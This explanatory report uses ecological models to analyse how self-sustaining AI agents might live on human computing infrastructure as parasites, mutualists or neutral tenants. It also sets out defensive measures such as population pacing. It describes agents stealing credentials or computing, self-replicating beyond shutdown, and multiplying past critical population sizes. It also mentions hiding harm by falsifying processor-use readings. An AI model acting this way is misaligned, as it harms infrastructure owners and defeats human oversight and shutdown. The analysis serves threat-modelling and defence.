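# Parasitic, Mutualistic or Indifferent: How Self-Sustaining AI Agents Might Live on Human Computing Infrastructure

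## What it means for an AI agent to live on someone else's computers

A self-sustaining AI agent is an AI system that obtains the computing resources it needs to keep running without relying on a fixed human sponsor. "Agent" here means a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by browsing, running code, sending messages or buying services. Most agents have a sponsor, a person or company that pays the bills and can end the work by no longer paying. A self-sustaining agent would still run on machines that people own, power and repair, and it might leave those people worse off, better off or unaffected.

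Biologists sort relations between species in the same way, and some writers on AI have borrowed their vocabulary. Hu and Rong (2025), in *On the Day They Experience*, a speculative essay, describe today's AI systems as "more like renters than owners" of their hardware and imagine future relations with people that run from predation to symbiosis. (Adele Lopez's 2025 post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* attached the phrase "parasitic AI" to chatbot personas that exploit their users, which is a different subject.)

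### What an agent needs and who supplies it

Every agent needs a model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. An agent can send requests to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or it can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, explains how this choice affects the hardware an agent needs. An agent that calls a company's model can work from a consumer laptop because the heavy computation happens in the company's data center, while one that runs its own weights needs access to processors that can do that computation. Both kinds also need an orchestration program, which breaks the goal into steps and calls the tools, and storage that preserves their memory between sessions.

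The owner of the machine buys the electricity that the agent uses. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade over blockchains, puts hardware and energy in its bottom layer because without them an agent "cannot execute or persist". The agent gets network access from an internet provider and from each website or service that admits it or fails to keep it out.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, at a cost of about 75 dollars. Customers, donors or a developer's seed money might cover that, but the researchers warn against assuming that an agent would pay at all. If it steals computing, someone else has to pay. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) list other ways an agent could get computing: using stolen access keys for a company's model, running an open-weight model on other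 people's machines, or moving its own weights to an outside server.

### Paying, copying and adapting

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a long-lived AI system that sustains itself on resources it obtains and manages, without continuing human involvement in running it. Such a system has four properties: it performs tasks without real-time oversight; it acquires and spends resources without a fixed human sponsor; it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down; and it changes its behavior when conditions change. In this report, a self-sustaining agent needs only the second property, so the term covers more systems than "self-sovereign" does.

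Discussions of such agents often conflate three abilities: paying their own costs, copying themselves and adapting to change. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for the first as E[R] ≥ C, meaning that expected revenue over some period at least equals operating cost, which consists of model calls, outside tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition on one rented server still stops when that server stops. Copying removes this weakness if new instances start faster than existing ones are shut down. Adapting means revising strategies, tools or code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income dries up. Qu and colleagues place sponsored tools at Level 1, self-funding agents at Level 2, self-copying agents at Level 3 and adaptive agents at Level 4.

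The ladder lists the abilities in a convenient order, but each can occur without the others. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, have spread without earning anything. A coding agent may rewrite its own tools every day while a company pays all its costs. An agent can also break even without paying for everything it uses, because the condition counts only the costs that fall on the agent. An agent that steals its computing therefore meets the condition more easily than one that rents.

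### Three relations and one test

In the nineteenth century the mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as the persistent living together of unrelated organisms, whether or not it causes harm. Bosch, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research*, give the usual subdivision by each partner's fitness. In mutualism both partners gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains at the other's expense.

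An AI agent's host is the machine, account or network it runs on, together with the owner who pays the bills. The relation is parasitic if the agent gains and the host is worse off than it would be without the agent. It is mutualistic (the everyday sense of "symbiotic") if both are better off, and indifferent if the agent gains and the host is unaffected. "Indifferent" describes the effect on the host, not the agent's attitude. Whether an owner is better or worse off depends on things like money, working machines and security, whereas a biologist would count a host's offspring.

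We can find out whether an agent is parasitic, mutualistic or indifferent by comparing its host's condition with the agent present and with it removed. Studies of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, show why this test needs a control. *Do cleaning organisms reduce the stress response of client reef fish?* recounts an early experiment in which researchers removed all the known cleaners from some reefs, and many other fish left within days. But the experiment had no control reefs, and several attempts to repeat the result failed. *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus* (Waldie, Blomberg and colleagues, 2011) compared control reefs with reefs kept free of cleaner wrasse for eight and a half years. Resident fish were 37% less abundant on the reefs without the wrasse. Likewise, if a server owner deletes an agent and the power bill falls, the owner needs a comparable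 server that still has its agent to know what caused the fall.

The claim that the agent benefits also needs evidence. Biologists have often compared hosts with and without their microbes, but *The symbiont side of symbiosis* points out that they have far less often tested whether the microbes benefit.

### The same agent on an idle server and a busy one

To see how the test works, suppose a cloud company rents out servers for $2.00 an hour and each costs $1.20 an hour to run. A *paying agent* rents a server that the company would otherwise switch off. An *idle-time agent* pays nothing and runs on a server that the company keeps on as a reserve, adding almost nothing to its running cost. A *displacing agent* also pays nothing, but it occupies a server that a customer would have rented.

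| Illustrative case | Company's hourly result with the agent | Without the agent | Difference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying agent | 2.00 − 1.20 = +0.80 | 0 | +0.80 | Mutualistic |
| Idle-time agent, no other work waiting | −1.20 | −1.20 | about 0 | Indifferent |
| Displacing agent | −1.20 | 2.00 − 1.20 = +0.80 | −2.00 | Parasitic |
| Idle-time agent, paying jobs waiting | −1.20 | 2.00 − 1.20 = +0.80 | −2.00 | Parasitic |

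The paying agent counts as mutualistic only if an hour on the server is worth more to it than the 2.00 it pays.

In the last row, demand has risen and paying jobs would now fill the reserve server. The idle-time agent therefore costs the company 2.00 an hour, even though its code and machine are the same as before. This cost can rise gradually. If paying jobs would have used the server in one hour out of twenty, the agent would cost 0.10 an hour on average. To keep the relation indifferent, the agent would have to give up the server whenever a paying job arrived. Rising demand also changes the paying agent's relation with the company from mutualistic to indifferent, because once other customers are waiting to pay the same price, the company would lose nothing if the agent left.

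The effects of living symbionts on their hosts also change with conditions. *Context dependence in the symbiosis between Dictyostelium discoideum and Paraburkholderia* reports that bacteria carried by a soil amoeba reduce its output of spores, but by less when food is scarce. Photosynthetic symbionts may take more from their hosts in the dark than they produce, according to *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*. So the labels parasitic, mutualistic and indifferent apply to an agent only under stated conditions, and a change in the price of computing can make a label wrong.

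A relation can also be parasitic when both sides consent to it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes the no-interaction baseline, which is each party's situation in the absence of the other, from the disagreement point, which is where each ends up if bargaining fails. The removal test uses the no-interaction baseline. Suppose an agent that could disable a company's other machines offers 0.50 an hour for a server that costs 1.20. If refusing would cost the company more than 0.70 an hour in damage, the company does better to accept. But it is still 0.70 an hour poorer than if the agent had never existed, so the relation is parasitic.

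### Who counts as the host

A single machine can involve several parties with different interests. If an agent uses stolen credentials to run on a customer's cloud account, it is parasitic on the customer, who pays 2.00 an hour and gets nothing in return. The provider collects that 2.00 and spends 1.20 running the machine, so it profits from the agent unless it has to refund the customer, in which case it loses the 1.20. Similarly, when an employee runs a useful agent on an office computer, the employee benefits while the computer's owner pays for the electricity.

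Biologists meet the same difficulty inside a single body. *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels* (Rózsa and Garay, 2023) notes that an infection can make cells grow, live longer and multiply, while the resulting tumor harms the organism they belong to. Adding these effects into one total would hide the conflict, so it is better to run the removal test for each party and say which one the label refers to. In the stolen-credentials case, the host is the customer, who bears the cost, even though someone else owns the hardware.

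An agent that calls a company's model has at least two hosts, since its orchestration program may run on one person's laptop while the model runs in a data center. The agent could burden the holder of the model account a great deal while barely affecting the laptop's owner.

### Counting agents

The burden an agent places on one host is separate from the number of hosts it reaches. Epidemiologists measure spread with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections that one infection produces when hosts are plentiful. An outbreak should continue if R0 is above one and die out if it is below one. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to demography, where it was a way to count offspring. In simple models, R0 is the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate, or β/γ (*Infectious Disease Modeling*,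 a 2025 review).

For agents, β is the number of new agents that each running agent starts per day, and γ, the removal rate, is the share of running agents lost per day from any cause. If an agent starts one copy every ten days on average (β = 0.1) and 5% of agents stop each day (γ = 0.05), R0 is 2. If the daily loss rises to 12.5%, R0 falls to 0.8 and the population shrinks, even though each agent copies itself as often as before.

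Crawley and Tanaka count a system as a new agent only if it is active and can help add more agents. Unused weights on a disk therefore don't count toward the population, and a controller and its internal subagents count as one agent if they act as one system.

R0 does not measure speed, since an agent with an R0 of 2 may take a day or a year to make its two copies. It does not measure severity either, so a population of paying agents with an R0 of 3 could benefit every server owner it reached. R0 also varies with circumstances. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values for measles alone ranging from 3.7 to 203.3. Once hosts become scarce or owners defend them, the effective reproduction number is more relevant because it does not assume that every host is open.

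### Three ways a relation can be stable

Whether a relation between agents and hosts could last depends on what might disturb it. The relation is *numerically stable* if the numbers of agents and hosts return to their former levels after a disturbance, such as a mass shutdown.

*Evolutionary stability* means that no variant that treats the host differently can spread through the population. John Maynard Smith introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. F(a, b) is the payoff to strategy a when it meets strategy b. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every rare mutant M, either F(S, S) > F(M, S), or the two are equal and F(S, M) > F(M, M). *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the example of an unstable population of "Doves", which yield in a contest and can be invaded by a single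 aggressive "Hawk". Similarly, in a population of paying agents, a variant that stops paying saves 2.00 an hour and will spread unless something costs it at least as much.

A population's size can stay stable while its makeup changes. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* describes yeast cells that make an enzyme that breaks down sugar for their neighbors as well as themselves. After cheater cells without the gene for the enzyme invaded, the population settled at a size less than 10% smaller, but it had become less resilient, which could not be seen from its size alone.

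Server owners can also read logs and bills. A relation has *stability under response* if it survives after owners notice it and respond. A harmless relation may not be stable in this sense, because an administrator who finds an unknown program on a reserve server has good reason to delete it before working out whether it does any harm.

### From earning to evolving

One argument holds that self-sustaining agents will evolve whether or not anyone intends it. An agent that earns more than it spends survives and can use the surplus to buy computing for a copy, which can then do the same. Copies with traits that help them earn more leave more copies, so those traits spread. Hu and Rong describe this as a form of digital natural selection, in which agents that cannot obtain resources stop running and successful ones may replicate.

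The argument rests on four premises:

1. Some agents earn a lasting surplus over their costs.
2. The surplus goes into copies, and not to a developer or into reserves.
3. Copies start faster than owners, platforms and empty wallets remove them.
4. Copies inherit their parent's traits with some differences, and the differences affect how many further copies they leave.

Writing in April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence for the first premise. They cited a 2025 success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects. A higher rate would not establish the premise by itself, because an agent can finish a job and still spend more on it than it earns. They found no comprehensive benchmark that measures revenue and cost together. The second premise depends on who controls the money. A developer who shares one wallet with all the copies can withdraw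 the funds and halt the copying. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones.

Inheritance works differently in software than in organisms. A computer can copy a file exactly, so variation has to come from another source, such as an agent's edits to its successor's instructions, tools or code. Unlike random mutations, these edits can be directed at an improvement, and they could make change much faster. They can also break what already worked, a problem that Qu and colleagues regard as unsolved. If an agent can take up or drop a tactic at will, that tactic is no longer a fixed trait on which selection can act.

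Even if all four premises hold, they don't determine how the successful agents would treat their hosts. An agent that takes a server without paying saves 2.00 an hour that it can spend on copies, but it also gives the owner a reason to remove it. Whether the savings outweigh the risk of removal depends on how quickly owners notice and how much losing a server sets the agent back.

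## Population models: when agents multiply, level off or die out

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka model a population of agents by comparing how many start with how many stop. They were considering misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, that break into computers and run more agents there. The same method applies to agents that buy their computing, with purchases replacing break-ins.

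Each agent in the population model has a fixed combination of AI model, tools and budget. If the population contains several kinds of agent, their proportions stay the same as it grows. A new member can be either a copy of an existing agent or an AI system that was already running when an agent recruited it.

### Agents that work alone

Suppose first that every agent tries on its own to add more agents, once a week. The attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ new agents on average, and a share μ of all running agents stops each week. A population of N agents then gains κqN agents a week and loses μN, so it grows only if

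q > μ/κ

If a fifth of the agents stop each week (a removal rate of μ = 0.2) and each success adds one agent (κ = 1), the population grows only if agents succeed more than 20% of the time. This is the same as requiring R0 = κq/μ to exceed one, where κq is the number of new agents each agent adds per week. Population size doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling N doubles both gains and losses. A thousand agents that each succeed 15% of the time shrink by the same percentage each week as ten would.

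### Agents that work together

Now suppose all N agents join in one attempt each week. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN agents. The break-even success rate is still μ/κ, but a larger group may be more likely to reach it.

To work out how much more likely, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps: finding an opening, getting access, obtaining a model and computing, setting up the new agent and checking that it runs. They assume that searching one level deeper solves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. But each extra level multiplies the number of paths to explore, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the work done. If N agents do N times the work of one, the probability of failure falls slowly as the group grows:

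1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and g is the *collaboration gain*. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even rate p* and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − p*)]^(1/g)

Their worked example starts with 16 agents and a collaboration gain of 0.035. The agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even. The bracket is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, the exponent is 1/0.035 ≈ 28.6, and 1.125 raised to that power is about 28.9. Multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463.

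With μ = 0.2 and κ = 1, the 16 agents gain 1.6 agents a week on average and lose 3.2. A thousand agents of the same individual ability succeed about 22% of the time, so they gain 221 a week and lose 200. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after W. C. Allee, who found with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The effect can also cause small founding populations of plants and animals to die out. A laboratory that tested only the 16 agents would see a population that cannot sustain itself, and might then deploy a thousand agents, which would be enough to keep the population growing.

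With a gain of 0.035, doubling the group cuts the probability of failure by only 2.4%, so a modest change in the break-even rate changes the critical size a lot. If 25% of agents stopped each week instead of 20%, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. At 30% it would be about 21,000, and at 15% it would be 82. In this model, removing agents slightly faster makes owners much safer, and slowing down slightly has the opposite effect.

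### What the critical size depends on

In the model, computing never runs out. Each success adds agents in proportion to the number already running, so a thousand agents that found one opening could each use it to start another agent. A flaw in widely used software might work like that, but a stolen account with a spending limit would not. Suppose instead that a success made room for 200 agents, however many had taken part. With the same success curve and weekly losses of 20%, the 16 agents would gain 20 a week on average, despite starting far below the supposed critical size, and their numbers would level off near 170 rather than growing without limit.

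The model also keeps the loss rate constant, although a larger population leaves more traces and owners might remove a larger share of it. That could stop growth, because the success rate rises slowly with population, from 20% at 463 to 26% at 4,630. If weekly losses rose from 20% to 27% over the same range, the population of 4,630 would be shrinking. However, defenders who can clean only a fixed number of machines a week would remove a smaller share of a large population.

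Crawley and Tanaka also worked out what happens if extra agents contribute less than the first ones. They kept the other numbers from the example and used 1,500 agents as an illustrative scale for the last two cases.

| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Above about 463 |
| Rises more slowly (as N to the power 0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
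| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550; none if the gain is 0.0259 or less |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610; none if the gain is 0.0332 or less |

In the last case, useful work falls only if agents cannot avoid congestion. If the surplus agents could sit idle or split into separate groups, useful work would level off instead.

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth, because the evidence on collaboration comes from tasks other than starting new agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working exploit for a known software flaw, the fitted gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the worked example, the critical size would be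 about 1,780 at the lowest gain and about 88 at the highest. If useful work levels off as in the table, the lowest gain would rule out growth. Each fit rests on three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the model is consistent with the data.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups, with up to 1,024 agents rebuilding the document converter pandoc from scratch in six hours without a central manager. One agent's version passed 33.89% of the tests, compared with 50.94% for 128 agents and 55.06% for 1,024. On average, each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that. Crawley and Tanaka's formula treats the collaboration gain as constant, but here it fell from about 0.06 to about 0.04, so extrapolating from the smaller groups would have overestimated the largest group's score.

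Other results are less favorable to collaboration. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of AI teams trained on a shared reward, found that coordination took 12% of working time when the lead agent had one specialist and 30% when it had eight. On research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, teams of up to four specialists scored slightly higher than a single agent (0.198 against 0.185), but teams of up to eight did no better than one agent (0.181).

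*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. Starting a new agent involves both kinds of work. Many agents can look for openings at once, but gaining access, installing a model and configuring it have to happen in order. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, well above the 10% to 20% in Crawley and Tanaka's example.

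However, Kim and colleagues held the total computing budget fixed, so each extra agent left less for the others. In a growing population, each agent brings its own computing. The experiment therefore measures the overhead of coordination, and a team that does worse under a fixed budget might still do better with a larger one.

### Looking for the threshold before reaching it

Crawley and Tanaka propose *population pacing*, in which laboratories gradually raise the number of agents in controlled environments. At each population size, laboratories would measure how often the agents succeed in gaining computing power, how many more agents that power could support, and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorized agents. Crawley and Tanaka call these measurements *ecological red teaming*, after the practice of attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. Laboratories would have to repeat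 them for each new generation of models, because more capable agents have a lower critical size.

They state that the model "does not establish whether current agent populations are already near" a threshold. They also note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but has published cybersecurity results only for groups of up to 16.

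A laboratory would learn little from small increases above 16 agents. In the worked example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate from 10% to 12.2%. Testers would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 256 agents the success rate is 18.3%, and testers would need only about 270 attempts at each size to detect the difference from 16. But larger groups bring the test closer to the size it is meant to avoid.

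### Adding the host

Hosts enter Crawley and Tanaka's model only through the chance of success and the rate of loss, so the model cannot show whether agents harm them. A pair of equations can. Let x be the amount of working infrastructure, scaled so that it settles at 1 when there are no agents, and let y be the number of agents, on a scale of its own:

dx/dt = x(1 − x + ay)

dy/dt = y(bx − d − y)

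The left-hand sides are rates of change. The effect of agents on infrastructure is a, which is negative if they harm it and positive if they help it. The term b is how much infrastructure helps agents multiply, and d is the rate at which they would stop without it. The final −y represents agents hindering one another. With no infrastructure (x = 0), the number of agents can only fall.

This is a textbook form for two interacting species, and *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) reviews it along with several others. Its use for agents here is illustrative, and the numbers below are not measurements.

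At a steady state with agents present, both brackets equal zero, so x = 1 + ay and y = bx − d. Solving the two together gives

x = (1 − ad)/(1 − ab) and y = (b − d)/(1 − ab)

With b = 1 and d = 0.5, three values of a give the three relations:

| Effect on infrastructure (a) | Infrastructure without agents | Infrastructure with agents | Agents | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | Parasitic |
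| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Mutualistic |

The steady state is stable in all three cases. Small deviations from it follow a two-by-two matrix with rows (−x, ax) and (by, −y), and they die away if the sum of the diagonal entries is negative and the determinant is positive. The sum, −(x + y), is always negative. The determinant, xy(1 − ab), is positive whenever ab is below 1, and ab is −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the three cases.

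Steady numbers of servers and agents alone therefore do not show whether the agents are parasitic, indifferent or mutualistic. Suppose monthly surveys of a region keep finding 1,000 working servers and a steady population of agents. With the values above, the agents are parasitic if the region would have 1,200 servers without them, indifferent if it would have 1,000, and mutualistic if it would have 667.

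The agents' early growth does not distinguish the three cases either. While agents are rare, infrastructure stays close to 1 and the agents multiply at the rate b − d = 0.5, whatever the value of a. Their R0 is b/d = 2 in all three cases.

Recovery after a disturbance does not reliably distinguish the three relationships. In the example, small deviations fade at a rate of 0.58 per unit of time in the parasitic case, 0.50 in the indifferent case and 0.35 in the mutualistic case. This order is not general, since Stone (2020), in *The stability of mutualism*, found that mutualism made model communities more resilient once the calculation included the species' densities. In this model, only the parasitic case overshoots its steady state before settling, but the overshoot is only around a thousandth of the original disturbance, and Hale and Valdovinos describe models in which mutualists also oscillate.

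The removal test separates the three cases. Hale and Valdovinos classify a steady state as mutualistic if both species reach higher densities than they would alone, or if adding more of one allows the other to grow. The second criterion suggests a milder test, in which an investigator could remove only a few agents and measure how infrastructure changes. In this model, infrastructure rises if a is negative and falls if a is positive.

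### Why mutual benefit can run away

The populations level off only if *ab* is below 1, because agents and infrastructure support each other's growth. One extra agent supports *a* extra units of infrastructure, which support *ab* extra agents, which lead to *ab* times as many again. The total effect is 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *ab*) if *ab* is below 1. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the total is 2, so the mutualistic agents settle at 1 instead of 0.5. With *a* = 0.9 and the same *b*, it is 10, and the agents settle at 5. At *a* = 1, the sum has no limit, and both populations grow forever.

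The ecologist Robert May called this a "silly solution". It arises because, in the model, the hundredth agent brings as much benefit as the first. In practice, a cloud company with one idle server gains from the first agent that rents it and nothing from a tenth that needs the same machine. Agents' payments might fund more servers, but only as long as the company can find power, chips and land for them.

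Ecologists fix the model by letting benefits level off. In the first equation, we can replace ay with ay/(1 + y), which approaches a but never exceeds it. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0.5, the populations in the original model would grow without limit. In the revised model, infrastructure cannot exceed 3, and it settles at 2.28 with agents at 1.78. Hale and Valdovinos found that, across many kinds of mutualism model, the partners coexist stably at high numbers once benefits level off.

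They also found that thresholds tend to appear at low numbers when one partner cannot live without the other. If d rises to 1.1 in the repaired model, agents stop faster than infrastructure at its normal level can replace them, so a small population dies out. Past a tipping point, with agents at 0.13 and infrastructure at 1.23, the two support each other and settle at 0.77 and 1.87. Helpful agents can therefore have a critical population size too, but they need numbers to build up the infrastructure they live on, rather than to break in as in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

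### A larger model of people and AI

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) applies similar mathematics to people and AI systems in general. The model tracks the material viability, trust and social legitimacy of each participant, along with the development of each AI system. To stop runaway growth, it subtracts a fourth-power term from the quantity that the whole system tends to increase. This term slows an AI system's development by an amount that grows with the cube of its current level. Chakraborty proves that every starting point leads to the same steady state if self-limitation, governance and penalties on conflict together outweigh mutual reinforcement. This condition plays the same role as ab < 1 in the two-population model.

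Chakraborty then simulated a simpler version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which both sides gained little. AI dominated mainly when its development started high. In a separate comparison, removing governance cut a coexistence score from 0.991 to 0.320, while excessive governance cut it to 0.352 by holding back AI development.

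These percentages describe the grid of starting points that Chakraborty chose, not the probability of each outcome. Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of a stylized model, not as measurements. Excessive governance scores low partly by definition, because the score counts AI development as a good. The simulated system has three possible outcomes, so it cannot meet the condition under which the theorem guarantees only one.

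The formal model's theorem also does not cover parasitic relations, in which one side gains while the other loses. The model's equations follow the slope of a single shared quantity, so any two participants must affect each other equally. If an AI system helps a person, the person must help it to the same degree. The simulations, however, do allow the two sides to benefit unequally.

### When the relation depends on the number of agents

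In the two-population model, *a* is a fixed number, so agents that help infrastructure when they are rare also help it when they are common. *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism* (Mian, Billiard and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework in which the relation can change as the two populations grow or shrink. Agents on rented servers could go from helping infrastructure to harming it if the first few filled idle machines and later ones displaced other customers or overloaded the network.

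Replacing ay in the first equation with y(0.5 − y) makes agents help infrastructure when y is below 0.5 and harm it when y is above 0.5. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, the populations settle at x = 1 and y = 0.5, the same values as when agents have no effect. If owners removed every agent, infrastructure would stay at 1, so the agents would count as indifferent under the removal test. But if owners removed half the agents and kept the number there, infrastructure would rise by about 6%.

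## How harmful a parasite becomes: theory and evolution experiments

The population models took the harm that agents do to their hosts as given. But if copies inherit how hard their parent exploits a machine, selection can change the amount of harm. Biologists have studied the same process in parasites, where they call the harm *virulence*. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015), a review of theory and experiments, notes that most models measure virulence as the extra death rate that infection causes.

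### Why parasites do not always become harmless

Biologists once commonly believed that parasites evolve to be harmless, because a parasite that kills its host ends its chance to spread. According to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, experiments never confirmed this as a universal trend, and critics began to attack the idea in the 1940s.

The argument compares a population of mild parasites with a population of deadly ones, whereas selection acts on variants within one population. Suppose a deadly variant infects three new hosts before killing its own, while a mild variant stays in its host longer but infects only two. The deadly variant becomes more common, even if hosts become scarce as a result.

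In one experiment, a parasite of insect larvae became more virulent until its hosts went extinct, whereas earlier experiments with the same parasite had found that virulence fell. *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution* suggests that differences in method explain the conflicting results. The earlier researchers collected spores only from dead larvae, 35 to 50 days after egg laying, and discarded any spores already released. In the later experiment, parasites that released their spores early had an advantage.

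### The trade-off model

Roy Anderson and Robert May replaced the old belief with a calculation in papers published around 1980. It splits the removal rate in the formula for R0 into two parts: a background rate m, at which stays in a host end for reasons unrelated to the parasite, and a rate v, at which they end because of the harm it does. With β again as the transmission rate,

R0 = β/(m + v)

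For an agent, v is the rate at which its own exploitation ends its stay, for example by crashing the machine or using up the account's credit. If β and v were independent, the best v would be zero. The model assumes that they are linked, because a parasite that takes more from its host can make more copies of itself. Suppose that transmission rises with the square root of the harm rate, so that β = c√v, where c is a constant. A 1% increase in v then raises transmission by about 0.5%, and raises the total rate of loss by v/(m + v) percent. The two balance when v is half of the total, so the best harm rate is

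v = m

Suppose owners wipe 5% of machines a week for reasons unrelated to the agents, and c is about 0.894:

| Harm rate per week | New agents per week | Average stay | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.1 | 16 weeks | 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 10 weeks | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 4 weeks | 1.6 |

An agent that does four times the amount of harm that maximizes R0 has the same R0 as one that does a quarter of that amount. Williams and Day (2001), in *Interactions between sources of mortality and the evolution of parasite virulence*, explain that in many such models the strain with the highest R0 is evolutionarily stable, provided that different strains do not compete inside one host.

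If owners instead wipe 20% of machines a week, the best harm rate for an agent rises to 20%. An agent that still does 5% harm has an R0 of 0.8 and dies out, while one that does 20% harm has an R0 of 1 and just replaces itself. Frequent wiping therefore leaves fewer agents but favors those that exploit their hosts faster, because an agent gains little by preserving a host that will soon be wiped.

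Experiments on this prediction have given mixed results. Cressler and colleagues describe several in which parasites became more virulent when their hosts died early. But when Dieter Ebert and Katrina Mangin replaced 80% of a host population, virulence fell. Later theorists explained that high mortality had reduced competition between parasite strains within each host.

The result v = m assumes that transmission rises as the square root of v. If transmission instead rises as v to the power k, the best harm rate for the parasite is km/(1 − k), which is a third of m when k is 0.25 and four times m when k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, extra harm always benefits the parasite. Measuring k for agents would require finding out how much faster they spread when they take more from a machine. Even among living parasites, Cressler and colleagues found few direct demonstrations of the trade-off.

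The model also predicts a limit only on harm that shortens the parasite's stay. An agent that adds a little to an electricity bill without the owner ever noticing loses nothing and could continue for years.

### When owners respond to harm

Now suppose that owners look for damage and remove the agents that cause it, so that the rate of loss rises five times as steeply with harm:

R0 = c√v/(m + 5v)

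The best harm rate falls to m/5, or 1% a week in the example. The average stay is still ten weeks, but the agents spread more slowly, and R0 is at most 0.89. Owners who respond to harm can therefore shrink the agent population and make the survivors milder. Indiscriminate wiping also shrinks the population, but it makes the survivors harsher.

Williams and Day describe mites that live in the ears of moths. The mites damage only one ear, however crowded it becomes, because a moth with two damaged ears would be worse at detecting bats. In the laboratory, without bats, infected moths live as long as uninfected ones. The danger from bats therefore favors mites that limit the damage they do, although a cause of death unrelated to that damage would favor mites that exploit the moth more.

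Many security measures catch quiet agents as well as disruptive ones. Suppose that scans remove an agent that exploits nothing at a rate s, and an agent with exploitation level e at a rate s(1 + be). Exploitation also ends an agent's stay directly at a rate ae, and unrelated causes end it at a rate u. In Williams and Day's model, more frequent scanning lowers the agent's best level of exploitation only if bu is greater than a. This is most likely when exploitation rarely ends a stay directly but greatly increases the chance of being caught.

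*Death is overrated* considers whether detection, rather than the death of the host, could limit the virulence of pathogens. An agent can avoid detection either by doing less harm or by hiding the harm it does, so detection favors mild agents only if owners can measure the harm itself. Some cryptocurrency miners limit their own processor use, but an agent could also falsify the reading of processor use and take as much as before.

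### New outbreaks and shared hosts

When hosts are plentiful, the fastest-growing variant increases its share of the population even if another has a higher R0. In the table, an agent with a 20% harm rate adds 0.4 new agents a week and has a 25% weekly rate of loss, so its numbers grow by 15% a week. Agents with a 5% harm rate increase by only 10% a week, but they have the higher R0 and do better once free hosts become scarce.

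Cressler and colleagues report an experiment that showed this change using two strains of phage lambda. This virus infects bacteria, and it can either burst its host and infect others or join the host's genome and pass to its daughter cells. The strain that mostly burst its hosts dominated early in the epidemic, but the milder strain won as infection became common. A mathematical model had predicted this. Similarly, even if the first self-sustaining agents treated their hosts harshly, later ones might not.

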